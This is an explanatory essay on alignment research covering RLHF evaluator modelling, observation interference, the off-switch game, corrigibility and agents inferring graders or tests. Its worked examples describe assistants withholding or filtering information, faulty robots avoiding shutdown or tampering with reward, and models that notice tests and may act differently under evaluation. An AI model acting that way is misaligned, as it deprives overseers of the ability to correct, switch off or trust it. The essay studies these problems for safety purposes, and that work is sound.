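A learning system with an accurate model of what evaluators believe when they see each log can correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF had failed. The corrected method found the best policy in three, one of them by luck.

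Goal inference failed in the first case in the table because a log that reports a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Only the average value of the two kinds of success can be inferred from the feedback. A reward function that gives a huge bonus for succeeding with errors suppressed therefore fits the feedback as well as the true one, as long as the average stays the same. No amount of this feedback can distinguish the two reward functions, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

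When there is no such ambiguity, the method tolerates small mistakes in the assumed beliefs. However, people do not form probabilities over every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes beliefs by features, such as how accurate or clear a report seems. The evaluator's score is the sum of each feature's believed strength times its value to the evaluator.

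Suppose an evaluator gives 8 points to a report that seems accurate and clear, and 3 to one that seems clear but inaccurate. Clarity must then be worth 3 points and accuracy 5. If the first report was actually inaccurate, the learning system should give it 3 points instead of 8.

This works only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. If the evaluator saw every report as either accurate and clear or inaccurate and unclear, the scores would show only that the two features are worth 8 together. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the beliefs span, in the linear algebra sense, all the combinations of features that can occur.

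The system can use its own, richer list of features in place of the evaluator's if a linear translation turns that list into the evaluator's features and agrees with the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest building such lists from the internal representations of large AI models. Their paper is theoretical, so it is not yet clear whether this would work with real evaluators.

### Why a helpful assistant may withhold information

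RLHF can teach an assistant to hide information because it rewards behavior that looks good to the person judging it. An assistant that shares the person's goal has less reason to hide anything, but *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that it may still have a reason to. The paper studies assistance games in which the person and the assistant may each see only part of the world.

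An assistant that shares the human's reward often does best by keeping the human informed. Suppose an installation works half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment that gains 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it did not. Without a log showing whether it worked, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the human should not run it and gets 0. With a log, the human runs it only when the installation worked and averages 0.5, so the best assistant turns logging on.

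Emmons and colleagues say that an assistant interferes with observations if it takes an action that leaves the human less informed than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. The assistant may do this to pass on something only it knows. For example, a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the user's other software. If it cannot send a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. If four versions are available and only one is compatible, a user who picks at random succeeds a quarter of the time with the full list and every time with the shortened one.

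This reason disappears if the assistant knows nothing that the human does not, or if it can freely explain what it knows. It also depends on how we define interference. If the user knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, the shortened list shows which ones will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the definition takes the assistant's whole policy into account, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere.

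An assistant may also distort a choice to learn what the human wants. Suppose a user is picking one of two computers, both built for ordinary processing. Later, the assistant will have to choose for the user between an ordinary computer and one built for graphics. If it makes one of the first two look like a graphics machine, the user's choice will reveal which kind the user prefers. The assistant has no reason to do this if the user can state the preference. The user could also signal it through a prearranged code, such as picking the first computer to mean "graphics", but few real users would.

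A third reason is that people make mistakes, which better communication does not remove. Suppose one of two settings for a command is better, by either 1 point or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives the exact difference, or a summary that says only which setting is better. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, a user who reads the summary expects a difference of 4 and chooses correctly 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93 points. A user who reads the manual chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the difference is 7, but only 73% of the time when it is 1, for an average of 3.86. The summary is better because this kind of user makes more mistakes when the difference seems small. A perfectly rational user would do equally well with either.

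Emmons and colleagues expect assistants to have such incentives in practice even when they can send messages, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. This complicates oversight, because someone who sees an assistant remove items from a list cannot tell from that alone whether it is helping the user or hiding something.

### Does uncertainty make an agent accept correction?

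Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction and lets people switch it off. An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal changes this.

In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human, U, is uncertain. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. A rational human allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is never less than the better of the other two options:

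E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The human's decision is then valuable information, because the robot learns from it whether the action is good.

For example, suppose an assistant wants to send a report to every client. It estimates that sending it has a 70% chance of gaining 10 and a 30% chance of losing 20. Sending the report at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. First asking a boss who always decides correctly has an expected value of 7, because he will stop the report if sending it would do harm.

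If the boss makes mistakes, whether the assistant should ask him depends on how confident it is that the report will do good. Suppose he decides correctly with probability q, whether or not the report is harmful. Asking is then worth 13q − 6, which is better than sending the report at once if q is above 0.54. But if the assistant is 98% sure that the report will do good, it should ask only if q is above 0.96. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch.

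For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they calculate its incentive to wait as

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′(U) measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot should wait if Δ is positive. The robot's uncertainty and the human's good judgement increase Δ, while the robot's confidence that the action is good or bad tends to reduce it.

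*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that if the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty is not always enough. In the report example, the assistant that is only 70% sure should still ignore a boss who is right half the time. Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the robot less useful.

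### When the agent's model is faulty

These results assume that the robot correctly calculates its belief and the value of each outcome. Carey shows that they depend heavily on this assumption. In one of his games, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is a hidden parameter equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. There is also a 10% chance that a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus.

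A robot with this error values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes the action whatever the human tells it about θ. The human loses 50 in the 5% of games where the robot is faulty and θ is 1. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average result is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05. An off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects to lose by shutting down.

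Carey then tries several repairs:

- **Force the robot to obey a shutdown order.** The human asks for the safe action and shuts the robot down if it does something else. The average rises to 0.9, but becomes negative again if a faulty robot can avoid the situations in which it could receive the order.
- **Give the robot a large reward for shutting down.** The robot now shuts down even when it works properly, so it achieves nothing.
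- **Give it a reward equal to what it loses by shutting down.** The robot no longer cares much either way, so even a tiny advantage from avoiding the off switch is enough to make it do so.

Carey concludes that shutdown should rely on a small, simple module that engineers can verify, not on the whole reward function and prior being right. The robot must also have no reason to remove or avoid this module, and he leaves how to ensure this as an open problem.

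### When the agent has little left to learn

Even an agent that works as intended may stop deferring to humans. The assistant with the report waits because the boss knows something it does not. If it could learn the same thing from the boss's old emails, it would have no reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about the goal. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn the goal from those, and then decide for itself.

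*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on a dispute between two AI safety groups, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, so it has a reason to learn more. But if it has no doubt that humans want paperclips, their protests will not change its plan. Critics of assistance games call this the problem of fully updated deference.

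An agent that has learned a person's true goal no longer needs correction, but one that started with a wrong prior can become certain of a false goal and still need it, like the employee who thinks her boss cares about length.

The agent has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain about something the human's decision can help settle. It is therefore not enough to reply that the agent will always be uncertain because human goals are never fully identifiable. If the agent can't tell whether people press the switch to prevent harm or because they always do what they want least, it learns nothing from a press about whether its action was good.

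*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving an agent separate objectives in strict order of priority, instead of relying on uncertainty. Safety ranks above the task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh it. The paper proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet all five standard criteria for corrigibility throughout a certain class of environments. In these environments, the agent can shut down for a reward of 0, or tamper with its reward so that it always receives more than twice the normal maximum. Designers who use separate objectives would still have to specify the safety objectives correctly.

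An agent that is uncertain about its goal therefore has a good reason to consult people while it is still learning from them. People also need a way to stop an agent that is confident and wrong.

### Inferring the grader or the test

An agent may infer a goal other than the user's. During training, the reward comes from a grader, such as a person, a set of software tests or another AI model, and what the grader rewards is also a hidden goal. When that differs from what the user wants, as in the CUDA example, an agent can earn more reward by inferring what the grader rewards than by inferring what the user wants. An agent may also infer that it is being tested, for instance because the task is unusually tidy or the user behaves like a simulated one. In 2026, evaluators reported that leading language models sometimes wrote during a test that they seemed to be in one. This does not prove that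 the models behave differently when they infer a test. But if a model does, its policy depends on a hidden parameter, whether it is being tested, and more tests of the same kind would not show how it behaves with real users.
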